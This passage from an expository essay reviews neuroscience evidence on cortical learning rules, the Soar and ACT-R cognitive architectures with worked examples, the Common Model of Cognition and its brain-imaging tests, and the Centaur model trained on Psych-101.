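| Layout of the patches | Small and regular | Larger and less regular | None |
| Clusters of long-range connections per tracer injection | 12 | 12 | 4 |

The rewired neurons were therefore as selective as normal visual neurons, but the map they formed was less orderly. Some of the disorder may come from the signal rather than the tissue, because a different type of retinal cell supplies most of the rewired pathway. Sharma and colleagues concluded that early activity significantly shapes the structure of the cortex, and took the remaining differences as a hint that the tissue limits this effect.

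To test how the animals used these signals, the same laboratory ran a companion experiment in which it rewired one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to respond one way to lights and another to sounds. When a light appeared where only the rewired pathway could detect it, the ferrets gave the response for light. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, recount that surgically destroying the normal visual relay afterwards made little difference, but destroying the rewired A1 left the ferrets largely unable to respond to lights on that side, while they still responded to sounds. The rewired pathway also let them tell fine stripes from coarse ones, though less sharply than normal vision does.

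Such wiring can also develop without surgery. *Aberrant retinal projections in congenitally deaf mice* (Hunt, 2005) describes abnormal connections from the eye in mice born deaf.

None of this proves that A1 and V1 learn by the same rule. The genes might contain several developmental programs, with the type of input determining which one runs, much as chemical signals determine whether a stem cell becomes muscle or bone. Visual input would then switch on a ready-made visual program in A1, with little general learning. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by raising animals with sights or sounds that evolution could not have prepared them for.

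### A test with 60,000 models

In *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity* (2011), Saxe, Bhand, Ng and colleagues evaluated the single learning algorithm hypothesis on a computer. They tested whether one algorithm could reproduce the receptive fields of neurons involved in vision, hearing and touch. A neuron's receptive field is the pattern of light, sound or touch that activates it.

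Each model had three stages. The first imitated the receptors in the eye, ear or skin. The second removed simple correlations from the signal, as a crude stand-in for the processing before the cortex. The third was a learning algorithm that received no labels or rewards. The simplest of the five algorithms tested was K-means, which starts with random templates, then repeatedly assigns each piece of data to the nearest template and moves each template to the average of its data. The others were independent component analysis, sparse coding, sparse autoencoders and restricted Boltzmann machines. All five tend to produce sparse representations, in which only a few units are active for any one input.

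Photographs and recordings were easy to get, but nobody had a suitable record of what hands touch. The team therefore asked volunteers in blue latex gloves to grasp objects dusted with white powder, then photographed the marks the powder left. The volunteers used different types of grip in the same proportions that another study had recorded in semi-free-ranging macaques.

| Sense | Training data | What the models reproduced | What they missed |
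|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Patches of ten outdoor photographs | Small edge detectors with realistic length, proportions and sharpness of tuning | The fineness of detail that real neurons prefer, round "blob" fields, and the full variety of shapes |
| Hearing | Speech and natural sounds | Wider frequency ranges in units tuned to higher pitches, and a realistic mix of preferences for rising and falling sounds | Timing: real neurons favour a middle range of speeds, while the models favoured slow changes |
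| Touch | 1,248 grasps | Fields confined to one finger and larger on the palm, with a realistic balance of excitation and inhibition | Anything to do with timing, which the photographs did not record |

The team then imitated three experiments on animals with abnormal experience. In those experiments, kittens wearing goggles that passed mainly one orientation developed a large excess of neurons tuned to it, and rats raised with a pulsing tone developed an excess of neurons tuned to its frequency. After surgeons joined two fingers of adult owl monkeys, many neurons came to respond to both fingers, although such neurons normally respond to only one. When the team altered the algorithms' data to match the animals' experience, all five algorithms changed in the same direction as the animals' neurons. The match for touch had a gap along the seam between the joined fingers, which Saxe and colleagues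 attributed to their glove, whose recessed seam rarely picked up powder.

Cortical neurons must learn at least part of their tuning from the signals they receive, because genes could not have evolved to encode responses to a laboratory tone or two fingers sewn together. These cases therefore count against the idea that input merely selects a ready-made program.

The study is weaker evidence that all areas learn in the *same* way. The search through each algorithm's settings produced about 60,000 models, and the reported fits use the best settings for each sense separately, so the hyperparameters were not held fixed. As a check, the team chose settings on one sense and applied them to the other two. The fits were slightly worse, but the pattern of successes and failures was the same.

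A harder problem is that all five algorithms did about equally well. Saxe and colleagues attribute this to the algorithms' shared search for a sparse representation that keeps the information in the input. They acknowledge that different biological mechanisms could produce similar outcomes for the same reason. If V1 used something like K-means and A1 something like sparse coding, the results would have been much the same. The study shows that one rule *can* account for much of the early cortical processing of three senses. But it covers only the simplest, linear part of what neurons do, at the first cortical stage, in a system that takes no actions.

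### Different starting points and a timetable

Genes give cortical areas different starting points before the animal has had much experience. *Fate and freedom in developing neocortical circuits* describes a protein, COUP-TF1, whose concentration rises from the front of the developing cortex to the back. In mice without working COUP-TF1, the sensory areas shrink and shift backwards. Another protein, FGF8, can induce an area resembling the primary touch cortex where none would normally form.

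Results from transplant experiments conflict on how fixed these identities are. When researchers moved visual cortex from rat embryos into the touch cortex of newborn rats, the tissue developed structures like the barrels that normally process signals from individual whiskers. In a more recent experiment, neurons grown from stem cells kept the molecular markers and connections of visual cortex after being transplanted into motor cortex, and they survived only if the type of neuron matched the site.

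The pattern also changes with age. Surveys summarised in *Cortical Cartography* compared gene activity in 11 areas of the human neocortex at 15 ages, from the embryo to late adulthood. The areas differed during development and later grew more alike, except for V1 and part of the prefrontal cortex, which lie at opposite ends of the sheet. Areas that look alike in adults can therefore have differed earlier. *An atlas of cortical arealization identifies dynamic molecular signatures* (Bhaduri, Sandoval-Espinosa and colleagues, 2021) noted that chemical gradients establish the rough areas, but that scientists still had a poor understanding of how finer differences arise. Input seems to play a part, since *Whole-cortex in situ sequencing reveals input-dependent area identity* (Chen, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) found that an area's identity depends on the signals it receives.

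How readily the cortex learns also depends on age. If a kitten spends its first months with one eye closed, nearly all the neurons in V1 end up responding to the open eye, and the other eye sees poorly after it opens. Closing an adult cat's eye has much less effect. A shared cortical rule would then have different initial weights in each area and settings, such as the learning rate, that change with age, so it would be less uniform than DQN.

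### The dispute over reorganisation

Makin and Krakauer argue that no cortical area takes on a truly new function. They accept that experience strengthens and weakens existing connections. They define reorganisation as requiring a new input (or a new output in motor cortex), a computation that the area does not normally perform, and evidence that both matter for behaviour.

Even the ferret experiments do not meet this standard. A1 received a new input and developed an orientation map, but one behavioural test required the animals to detect light and another, with fine and coarse stripes, concerned spacing, so neither tested whether they could judge orientation. Makin and Krakauer prefer an explanation that the original experimenters also suggested, that primary sensory areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality". They consider it an open question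 whether prefrontal cortex, which has a different layout, could have processed the same signals.

Their other examples fit the same explanation. Cats born deaf locate objects at the edge of vision better than hearing cats do. Cooling a patch of cortex temporarily switches it off, and cooling a region that normally locates sounds removed this advantage. The region was apparently still locating things, but by sight. Cooling A1 had no effect on the deaf cats' vision. In another experiment, cooling a visual area stopped both deaf and hearing cats from orienting to visual targets, so the auditory regions had not replaced that area.

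A brain area that responds to the sight of bodies in sighted people responds in blind people when they feel a model of a hand. Children born with dense cataracts begin to perceive some things immediately after surgery, even at 12 years old, which would be surprising if their visual cortex had taken on another function. A stroke around the time of birth usually leaves lifelong disabilities, whereas recovery ought to be much better if any patch of young cortex could learn any function. Language is a partial exception because it can move, but it moves to matching areas in the opposite hemisphere, which already process some language in healthy people.

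The best evidence on the other side also comes from blindness. *Evidence from Blindness for a Cognitively Pluripotent Cortex* (2017) reports that the visual cortex of blind people becomes sensitive to the grammar of spoken sentences and the difficulty of equations. Grammar is very different from vision, so it is hard to describe this as the visual cortex's usual computation applied to a new input. Saccone, Tian and Bedny (2024), in *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent*, draw on such findings to argue that young cortex can develop many different functions.

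In *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call Makin and Krakauer's criteria reasonable for reorganisation in the strict sense, but doubt that stronger existing inputs can explain responses that track the difficulty of a cognitive task. They also cite a study in which blind people with more activity in the visual cortex did better on grammar tasks, but this correlation is not the proof Makin and Krakauer want that the activity contributes to performance. Magnetic pulses over the back of the head make blind people misread Braille, but the effects of repeated pulses can spread to other brain regions.

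Xiao and colleagues also report evidence for an innate plan. In people born without eyes, the connections between early visual areas still follow the layout of the visual field.

*Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks*, by Tian and colleagues, compared brain scans of 475 newborns, 30 adults born blind and 50 sighted adults. In sighted adults, activity in the visual areas rises and falls more closely with areas for hearing, touch and movement than with prefrontal cortex. Blind adults show the reverse. The newborns' secondary visual areas were more like those of blind adults, which suggests that vision creates the sighted pattern. Their primary visual cortex (V1) fell between the two adult groups. A reviewer noted that the study did not test whether infant visual cortex can perform the functions it takes on in blind adults.

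A 2025 study supports Makin and Krakauer on adult brains. Textbook accounts held that after an amputation, the face's part of the touch map takes over the hand's part. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, including Makin, scanned three people before and after they lost an arm. The map of the missing hand was still there up to five years later, according to *Pandora's Box*. The comparison is clean because each person served as their own baseline, but it has little bearing on how the cortex learns in infancy.

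Age and location both seem to matter. *Thalamocortical architecture shapes structural and functional plasticity after early sensory loss* (Nishio, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that early blindness changed links across brain networks in the higher-order thalamus, while differences in the more direct sensory pathways correlated with differences in cortical structure. Deaf people also showed some of these changes, in links related to cognitive control.

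Much of this dispute is compatible with Mountcastle's hypothesis. Makin and Krakauer deny that areas change their function, but their account of the ferret experiments assumes that V1 and A1 had similar operations to begin with. Their evidence does count against a stronger claim that AI researchers sometimes drew from those experiments, that any piece of cortex could learn anything if given the right data. If a region still locates objects when its main sense is missing, something besides the incoming signal helped determine what it does.

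### Learning outside the cortex

Even if the neocortex were perfectly uniform, it would be only one of the brain's learning systems. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus, a structure beneath the neocortex, from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain. Afterwards Molaison could still hold a conversation and learn new motor skills, but he could no longer form lasting memories of events. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, help select actions and learn from reward. The dopamine neurons that send signals to them behave much like the error term in temporal-difference learning, firing in a burst after an unexpected reward and pausing when an expected one doesn't arrive. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, uses errors to correct the timing and force of movements.

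A shared cortical rule would show that one learning rule can serve several senses, which engineers could not assume when they were writing separate programs for images and speech. The same rule might still be unable to store a single event after one exposure or learn which actions lead to reward, since the brain appears to use other systems for much of that work. Evidence against a shared rule would not rule out a single algorithm for machines, because evolution built the brain by modifying older brains, while an engineer can start afresh with far more data than a child receives.

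The brain as a whole looks more like one fixed architecture than one learning rule. Its several parts seem to learn in different ways and work together on every task. Researchers try to measure this arrangement in brain-imaging tests of the Common Model of Cognition, a proposed general blueprint for minds.

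## How cognitive architectures explain many tasks with one set of mechanisms

The Common Model has its roots in Newell's (1973) complaint about psychology. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, he praised the papers at a symposium but could not see how such work would ever add up. He listed 59 effects that psychologists were studying, from how chess players take in a position to the moon illusion, and 24 either-or questions that drove their experiments, such as nature or nurture, and serial or parallel processing. Each new effect set off a burst of studies, but the questions never seemed to get settled. He guessed that thirty more years of the same work would produce another hundred effects and forty more questions.

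Newell put much of the blame on the flexibility of human behaviour. The same person can do a task in different ways, depending on goals, background knowledge and small details of the set-up. Someone adding a column of numbers, for example, might work from top to bottom or look for pairs that make ten. A theory that describes memory but not how people decide to use it can fit almost any result, because the theorist is free to invent a new method for each task. Newell's example was an influential 1968 model of memory by Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin. He thought it described memory precisely but did not specify what controls it, so every task needed a separate model.

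He suggested three remedies. Psychologists could build models complete enough to perform the task in an experiment, study a single complex task such as chess in full, or write one program that took the instructions for each small laboratory task and did them all, as a human volunteer does.

Newell made the third remedy the programme of his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*. He argued that a single system produces all of a person's behaviour ("It is one mind that minds them all"), so a theory of one part has to fit with the theories of the rest. He accepted that the mind may have modules, but thought a theory still has to explain how they work together. *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition* (Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom, 1996) compares separate theories to jigsaw pieces that different people have cut from the same picture, which may not fit together.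 Newell also thought that the data from any one experiment fit too many models. A model that has to keep the same memory and decision process across a hundred experiments can be adjusted much less to fit each one.

Herbert Simon, Newell's long-time collaborator, disagreed, and said at a later symposium that the game of twenty questions could be won. He preferred programs that each simulated one kind of task, and expected to find general principles by comparing them. It is easier to see which part of a small program has failed, but two such programs can rest on incompatible assumptions about, say, how long it takes to recall a fact.

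### One decision in Soar

Soar was Newell's own candidate for a unified theory. He began it in the early 1980s with two of his students, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. Soar treats every task as a search through a problem space, which consists of possible situations, called states, and operators that change one state into another. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1987), in *SOAR*, illustrate this with the eight puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three board with one empty cell. Suppose the board and the goal look like this:

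```
Start        Goal
2 8 3        1 2 3
1 6 4        8 _ 4
7 _ 5        7 6 5
```

Working memory holds a description of the current situation, including the goal and which cell each tile is in. Long-term memory consists of production rules of the form "if these conditions hold in working memory, then add this".

1. All the rules whose conditions match working memory fire in parallel. One rule proposes moving any tile that is next to the empty cell. It fires three times here, proposing to slide the 6 down, the 7 right and the 5 left.
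2. Other rules can add preferences, such as "this operator is better than that one" or "reject this operator". This continues until no rule has anything to add.
3. A fixed decision procedure reads the preferences. If they single out one operator, Soar selects it, and further rules carry out the move.
4. If Soar has no rule for comparing the three moves, the result is a tie. This is one kind of impasse, a point at which Soar does not have enough knowledge to continue. Soar responds by automatically creating a subgoal, which is to choose among the tied moves.
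5. Soar works on the subgoal with the same decision cycle. It can try each move on an imagined board and score the result, for example +1 if the tile arrives in its goal cell, −1 if it leaves its goal cell and 0 otherwise. Moving the 6 scores +1, and moving the 7 or the 5 scores −1.
6. The scores lead to a preference for moving the 6. This breaks the tie, so Soar removes the subgoal and makes the move.

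Soar then learns from the episode by chunking, which stores the result of a subgoal as a new rule. It traces the result back through the rules that produced it to find which facts from before the impasse they relied on. Those facts become the conditions of the new rule, and the result becomes its action. The score for the 6 depended only on that tile, the empty cell and the goal, so the new rule would be roughly "if a tile next to the empty cell belongs in that cell, moving it scores +1". The rule is not specific to the 6, so it also applies to other tiles and other starting positions. The next time a tile can move straight into place, Soar will have the score without trying out the move.

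The scope of a learned rule depends on how the programmer described the task. Newell and colleagues stored the location of each tile as a separate fact, which lets a rule ignore the tiles that don't matter. If they had stored the whole board as one string of nine symbols, chunking would have produced a rule for a single position. A learned rule can also be wrong. Newell and colleagues wrote a similar rule by hand that favors moves that put a tile in its goal cell, and they noted that it sometimes leads to a mistake.

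Other gaps in knowledge produce other subgoals. If no rule proposes an operator, the subgoal is to find one. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes a robot that has chosen to fetch something but has no rule that carries out "fetch" directly. In the subgoal, the robot breaks the job into remembering its location, finding the object, going to it, picking it up and returning. Each step may lead to an impasse and a subgoal of its own.

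The same cycle replaces a collection of separate problem-solving programs. Hill climbing, for example, means always taking the step that looks best. Soar does this without a hill-climbing module if its rules can score a state and prefer moves that lead to higher scores. With different rules, it carries out other standard search methods, of which Newell and colleagues list more than a dozen. They had tried Soar on puzzles, logic problems and about a quarter of the work of R1, an industrial program that configured computers for customers.

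### One retrieval in ACT-R

The psychologist John Anderson developed ACT-R, which gives more weight to modelling human thought in detail. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, by Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, describes the 2004 version. It has separate modules for vision, hand movements, goals and factual memory, among others. A central set of production rules coordinates the modules but can access only their buffers, each of which holds one item at a time. Similarly, people are aware of a fact they have just recalled but not of everything they know.

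Suppose a child has to type the answer to 3 + 4. One production rule matches the problem in the goal buffer and triggers a memory search for a fact about 3 and 4. The memory module searches all its facts in parallel and places the most active match, 3 + 4 = 7, in the retrieval buffer. Another rule matches the 7 there and triggers a command to the hands to type it. Only one rule can fire at a time, and each takes about 50 milliseconds.

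Each fact has a base-level activation B, which rises with use and falls with time:

B = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + …)

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the times since each past use of the fact, and d sets how quickly the effect of each use fades. Most models set d to 0.5. If the child used the fact 10 seconds ago and 100 seconds ago, the two terms are 10^(−0.5), or about 0.316, and 100^(−0.5), or 0.1. Their sum is about 0.416, so B is about −0.88. With only the more recent use, B would be about −1.15. If the child does not use the fact for another 1,000 seconds, B falls to about −2.79.

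The formula comes from a study in which Anderson and Lael Schooler examined how an item's past occurrences predict whether it will come up again. They found that the formula gives the logarithm of the odds that it will. On this account, forgetting is useful because it keeps the facts a person is most likely to need easiest to recall.

The current problem also activates related facts. Each number in the goal passes some activation to the facts that contain it, and each fact gets less if there are many of them. If the child knows five facts about 3 and five about 4, a typical setting of ACT-R adds 0.39, which brings the total activation A to about −0.49. The chance of retrieving the fact is then

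P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A − τ)/s))

where τ is a threshold and s is the amount of random noise, usually about 0.4. If τ is −1, P is about 78%, and ACT-R's formula for retrieval time gives about 0.21 seconds. After the extra 1,000 seconds, P is only about 3%.

The child could also count on her fingers. When several rules match, ACT-R chooses the one with the highest utility, PG − C, where P is the estimated chance that the rule will lead to success, G is the value of the goal, and C is the cost, usually measured in time. Suppose recalling the answer works 80% of the time and takes 1 second, while counting works 99% of the time and takes 4 seconds. If the goal is worth 20 seconds, counting has the higher utility, 15.8 compared with 15. If it is worth only 10 seconds, recall has the higher utility, 7 compared with 5.9. Noise sometimes reverses the choice, and ACT-R adjusts its estimates of P and C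 with experience.

None of these formulas refers to arithmetic, so the same ones would apply to recalling a French word or choosing a route to work. This is how ACT-R covers many tasks with one set of mechanisms. Soar's mechanisms are different, because it fires all its matching rules at once and chooses between operators, while ACT-R chooses between rules. According to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), Soar also puts no limit on the number of items in working memory. Newell's argument for a unified theory does not determine which architecture is right, so the choice has to depend on how well each matches human behaviour.

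### From one learning mechanism to several

For its first two decades, Soar was more uniform than ACT-R. All its long-term knowledge consisted of production rules, and chunking was its only way of learning. Newell and colleagues reported that chunking produced new strategies, improvement with practice and transfer between related tasks. But it was not enough for everything else, so Soar is not an example of one learning rule inside one fixed architecture.

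In *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird concluded that the early version of Soar dealt adequately with skills, but that there were significant questions about its knowledge of facts and past experiences. They attributed these problems mainly to the requirement that all learning go through chunking.

*Extending the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2008) explains why chunking has difficulty learning facts. Chunking stores the solution to an impasse, but an agent told that Ann Arbor is in Michigan has no impasse to resolve. Researchers worked around this with "data chunking", in which the agent interrupts its task and deliberately creates an impasse so that chunking can store the fact. To do this, the agent must know in advance what kinds of structure the fact might have. Data chunking also stores the fact in a rule, so the agent can retrieve it only with a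 cue that exactly matches the rule's conditions.

Chunking is also unsuited to learning from reward, which requires a small correction after every choice. Chunking happens only after an impasse, and it adds new rules without changing old ones. Laird and his colleagues therefore gave Soar several more ways to learn, including the following.

| Mechanism | What it learns from | What it stores | How Soar retrieves it |
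|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Reasoning in a subgoal | New rules | Exact match to a rule's conditions |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards that follow its choices | Adjusted ratings of operators, inside rules | Exact match to a rule's conditions |
| Semantic memory | Facts in working memory, or an existing database | Facts, without a time or place | Best partial match to a cue |
| Episodic memory | Working memory at the end of each decision | Snapshots in order of time | Best partial match, after which Soar can replay what came next |

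Soar's mechanisms can work together. When Soar cannot choose between two operators, reasoning in a subgoal can supply a first estimate of how good each one is. Chunking turns these estimates into rules, and reinforcement learning then corrects the estimates with an update much like that of temporal-difference learning. Laird also added visual imagery, which lets an agent check, for example, whether the letter A is symmetrical by working on a picture of it. He reported that imagery let Soar solve some spatial problems orders of magnitude faster.

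This history suggests that one mechanism can be general in principle and still do many jobs poorly. Data chunking showed that rules could hold facts, but it was too cumbersome to use in new domains. The Soar project's design principles now include functionality and performance, meaning that the system should have all the basic capabilities human cognition requires and run them efficiently. Both principles are reasons to add a new mechanism when an old one does a job badly.

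Soar remained a fixed architecture as it gained new memories. These memories serve every task, with none reserved for chess or driving, and the basic processing cycle did not have to change. However, Soar no longer relies on a single learning rule.

The additions resemble the brain's division of labour between the neocortex, the hippocampus and the basal ganglia. This resemblance is only weak evidence that any general learner needs such a division, because Laird took human abilities as his model. Soar's difficulties with facts and rewards also arose from its particular way of learning symbolic rules, so a neural network might not share them. According to Laird, the gaps lasted so long because researchers had mostly studied short laboratory tasks, in which an agent has little need to remember its past.

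### The Common Model of Cognition

By 2017, the developers of several architectures thought that they agreed on enough to write it down. Laird worked on Soar, Christian Lebiere on ACT-R, and Rosenbloom on a newer architecture called Sigma. Together they proposed a "standard model of the mind", which researchers now call the Common Model of Cognition. It has five main parts:

- working memory, which holds the current situation and connects the other parts
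- procedural long-term memory, which holds skills
- declarative long-term memory, which holds facts and experiences
- perception
- motor control.

Many processes run in parallel within and between these parts, but the system selects one action at a time, in a cycle that takes about 50 milliseconds in people. Complex behaviour comes from long sequences of these cycles, so the Common Model has no separate module for planning. The system can learn all its long-term knowledge gradually, as a by-product of acting. The model includes more than one kind of learning, since skills develop both through reinforcement learning and through a process that combines several steps into one, as chunking does.

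It is an outline, not a working program, so it cannot play chess or add numbers until someone fills in the details. The agreement behind it is also less convincing than agreement among independent groups would be. Soar and ACT-R are both production systems, which Newell said in 1973 were the only model of human control processes he knew of. Soar also took its formulas for activation in semantic memory from ACT-R. The architectures may therefore share some features because of their common origins, and their developers could have converged on the same mistake.

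In 2025, Laird and colleagues proposed extending the Common Model to metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Working memory would contain explicit descriptions of the agent's own abilities and reasoning, and the agent would reason about these as it reasons about anything else, without a separate metacognition module. For example, an agent that fails to recall a phone number could record the failure, judge that another attempt would probably fail too, and look the number up.

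Soar already has a limited form of metacognition, because an impasse makes the agent reason about a decision it could not make. In 2022, Laird rated this ability as only partial because it mainly concerns choosing and carrying out actions. He also noted that Soar agents have no explicit representation of themselves. If the proposal works, metacognition will be stronger evidence for unified theories than episodic memory was, because it will need only new information in working memory, whereas episodic memory needed a new mechanism.

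### Architectures compared with learning algorithms

Lehman and colleagues summarize the architectural approach as "BEHAVIOR = ARCHITECTURE x CONTENT". The content is knowledge, without which an architecture does nothing. An architecture is general because its fixed mechanisms can use knowledge about any task, whether learned or programmed, while a learning algorithm such as DQN's is general because it can acquire the knowledge for many tasks from experience. Laird similarly describes an architecture as the infrastructure that learns, stores and applies an agent's knowledge, "not a single algorithm or method for solving a specific problem".

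In practice, people have supplied much of the knowledge. Newell and colleagues wrote seven rules to define the eight puzzle. They hoped that Soar would eventually acquire such knowledge from the outside world, but until then the knowledge was "simply posited". TacAir-Soar, which flew simulated US military aircraft in the 1990s, is the largest Soar system and has more than 8,000 rules. It is an impressive demonstration that Soar can use a great deal of knowledge in real time, but poor evidence that Soar can become competent at a new task by itself.

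An architecture with enough hand-written content is general only in the trivial way that an ordinary programming language is. Laird raised this objection to earlier models of emotion that researchers had built from Soar rules alone. He wrote that these models used Soar "more as a programming language than as a cognitive architecture", because everything important in them came from the rules.

Rosie, a later Soar agent, learns much more of its knowledge. It has learned over 60 games and puzzles, including tic-tac-toe and sudoku, from instructions in a restricted form of English. A teacher explains the goal, the legal moves and any special terms, and Rosie is designed to generalise from a single teaching session. DQN had no teacher and no prior knowledge of games, but needed weeks' worth of play on each one. Rosie's speed depends on rules and facts that its developers gave it, such as how to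 interpret a sentence. Laird reports that Rosie makes little progress without close human guidance.

In 2022, Laird described an early-stage project to build a single Soar agent that would learn to play Atari games. The agent would start with general knowledge about two-dimensional games and receive simple instructions for each one. The team hypothesized that it could learn orders of magnitude faster than pure deep reinforcement learning. Even if it did, its advantage would partly reflect its prior knowledge, unless the deep learning system received the same help.

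The two kinds of generality can overlap. Soar contains learning algorithms, and DQN's developers chose its network, its hyperparameters and the reward it learned from. The two kinds differ mostly in how much knowledge about a task people have to supply.

Iuliia Kotseruba and John Tsotsos left deep learning out of their 2020 survey of 84 cognitive architectures because, in their view, researchers mainly used it to solve practical problems and it did not amount to a unified framework. Some deep learning models showed cognitive abilities, but only in limited domains. They did expect deep learning to play some role in future architectures. Their description of deep learning was reasonable when each system did one job, but it is much less accurate now that one general-purpose model can write, translate and program. There is still a case for keeping the categories separate, since an architecture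 is a theory of which parts a mind has, and a trained network does not come with such a theory.

In 2022, after 40 years of work on Soar, Laird wrote that it felt to him as if essential elements were still missing. Most of all, he missed the ability to "bootstrap", which is to start with the architecture and some innate knowledge and become capable across a wide range of tasks without heavy human supervision. This is close to what a single algorithm for general intelligence is supposed to do.

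Some researchers now use language models to supply Soar with knowledge that programmers would once have written by hand. In *CogRec* (2025), Soar queries a language model when it reaches an impasse, and chunking stores the answer as a rule. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to write Soar rules from descriptions in ordinary language. In both systems, Soar's fixed cycle still makes the decisions. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) compares ACT-R and Soar, mechanism by mechanism, with language agents, which are programs that use a language model to decide what to do next.

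## Tests of unified theories against human behaviour

Newell complained that psychologists seldom asked whether a mind built the way their theories described could function. A theory of short-term memory might correctly predict which words people forget from a list, yet imply that they have too little memory to follow a story. In 1980 and again in 1990, he listed 13 requirements for a theory of the whole mind, but each time he explained them in less than two pages.

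In 2003 John Anderson and Christian Lebiere, who both worked on ACT-R, cut the list to 12 criteria and wrote a question for each to use in grading theories. They then graded ACT-R and classical connectionism, the tradition of modelling thought with neural networks that David Rumelhart and James McClelland led in the 1980s.

| Newell's criterion | Question for grading | Connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|---|
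| Behave as an almost arbitrary function of the environment | Can it in principle carry out any computation, allowing for human slips? | Mixed | Better |
| Operate in real time | On its own timing assumptions, can it respond as fast as people? | Worse | Best |
| Behave adaptively | Would its behaviour work in the real world? | Better | Better |
| Use vast amounts of knowledge | How does its performance change as its knowledge grows? | Worse | Mixed |
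| Cope with errors and the unexpected | Can it run agents that survive in a changing environment? | Mixed | Better |
| Integrate diverse knowledge | Can it make everyday inferences and analogies? | Worse | Mixed |
| Use natural language | Is it ready to take a language test? | Better | Worse |
| Have a sense of self | Can it account for phenomena linked to consciousness? | Worse | Worse |
| Learn from the environment | Can it produce the variety of human learning? | Better | Better |
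| Acquire abilities through development | Can it account for how children develop? | Better | Worse |
| Arise through evolution | Does it relate to evolution and to other species? | Worst | Worst |
| Be realisable in the brain | Do its parts map onto brain processes? | Best | Worse |

Newell considered the first criterion the most important. People can learn almost any task, including air-traffic control and computer programming, which evolution cannot have prepared them for. The real-time criterion requires human speed in learning as well as acting, so a theory fails if it needs a lifetime of practice to learn what people learn in a week. The sixth criterion on Newell's own list was the use of symbols. Anderson and Lebiere replaced it with the ability to combine knowledge, because they thought a criterion should describe something a mind can do rather than a mechanism.

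Each column contains one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst". The grades therefore show where each theory is strong or weak, but not which is better overall. They are also the judgements of two people who had built one of the theories.

Anderson and Lebiere blamed connectionism's weaknesses on its failure to recognise a symbolic level of thought, where the mind works with things like words and rules. McClelland and colleagues replied that they did recognise such a level, but only as an approximation. For example, "add -ed to form the past tense" roughly describes what a network does with most English verbs, although the network contains only weights. On this view, symbolic models can be useful summaries, but the basic principles of thinking apply to the network's units.

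Anderson and Lebiere acknowledged that a theory could meet all 12 criteria and still not describe the human mind. It would also have to match the details of what people do and how their brains do it.

### The Common Model and brain connectivity

In 2021 Andrea Stocco and colleagues used brain scans to test the Common Model of Cognition, the outline that the developers of Soar, ACT-R and Sigma had agreed on. The scans came from 200 people, each performing seven tasks covering a wide range of mental abilities. They matched each of the model's five components to a brain region and used the links between components to predict connections between regions. They then fitted this network to the scans with dynamic causal modelling, a statistical method that estimates how strongly activity in one region drives activity in another.

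They fitted six rival layouts to the same scans. Three were hierarchies, in which signals pass through the regions in a set order, and three had a single hub region through which the others communicate. The Common Model fitted much better than every rival, both in each task and across all tasks combined.

This is direct evidence for one fixed architecture, because the same wiring diagram fitted every task. But the comparison can only find the best of seven candidates, and an untested one might fit better. The test also concerns which parts communicate, so it provides little evidence about what each part computes or how it learns. The three researchers who proposed the Common Model were among Stocco's co-authors, so it would be desirable for outsiders to run a test against rival models they choose themselves.

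### CogAct: one mechanism for many concepts

CogAct, the model in Bennett and Gobet's 2025 paper, uses one mechanism, chunking, for one task, learning concepts. Unlike in Soar, a chunk here is a group of items that memory has come to treat as one unit, as a practised reader takes in a whole word instead of five letters. In models of this family, a new pattern passes through a series of tests until it reaches the most similar chunk in long-term memory. If the two agree, the model can add detail to the chunk, and if they conflict, it adds a test that will separate them next time. A small short-term memory holds the chunks in current use.

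Bennett and Gobet first applied CogAct to categories defined by simple logical functions and to the artificial categories common in psychology experiments. Most psychological models of concept learning stop at artificial categories, but Bennett and Gobet then gave CogAct raw material from literature, chess and music, and it adapted to the growing complexity without any redesign. In the music study, they also simulated individual participants, whose judgements differed, so each simulation had to match one person's concepts rather than an average. The simulations learned from musical scores without ready-made knowledge, which Bennett and Gobet had criticised earlier models for using.

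Researchers compared CogAct's simulations with those of a deep-learning model. Their broader objection to deep learning is that its models, except GPT-type ones, need a different architecture for each kind of task. This work supports CogAct as a unified account of concept learning, but all its tasks involve categorisation. A program that recognises a style of chess cannot necessarily choose a good move, and CogAct does not address most of Newell's criteria, such as using language and acting in a changing world.

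### Centaur and Psych-101

The exception for GPT-type models matters because a language model can take in any task described in words. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) relied on this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* to build Centaur, a single network that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. They presented it in *Nature* as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

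They first assembled Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They then rewrote each participant's session as text. One text explains that the participant has to choose repeatedly between two slot machines, then lists every choice and its payoff in order. Others record people memorising digits, choosing between gambles, or picking the odd one out of three objects. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Centaur: a foundation model of human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), the team did the rewriting by hand and included only experiments that could be converted to text without losing much information.

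Centaur starts from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Binz and colleagues froze those weights and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original total. They trained the new weights to predict the participants' responses but not the rest of the text. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

The score for each prediction is the negative log-likelihood, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the person's actual response. Lower is better: the score is 0.22 if p is 0.8, and 0.69 if p is 0.5. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants, then tested it on the remaining participants and on experiments that were not in the training data.

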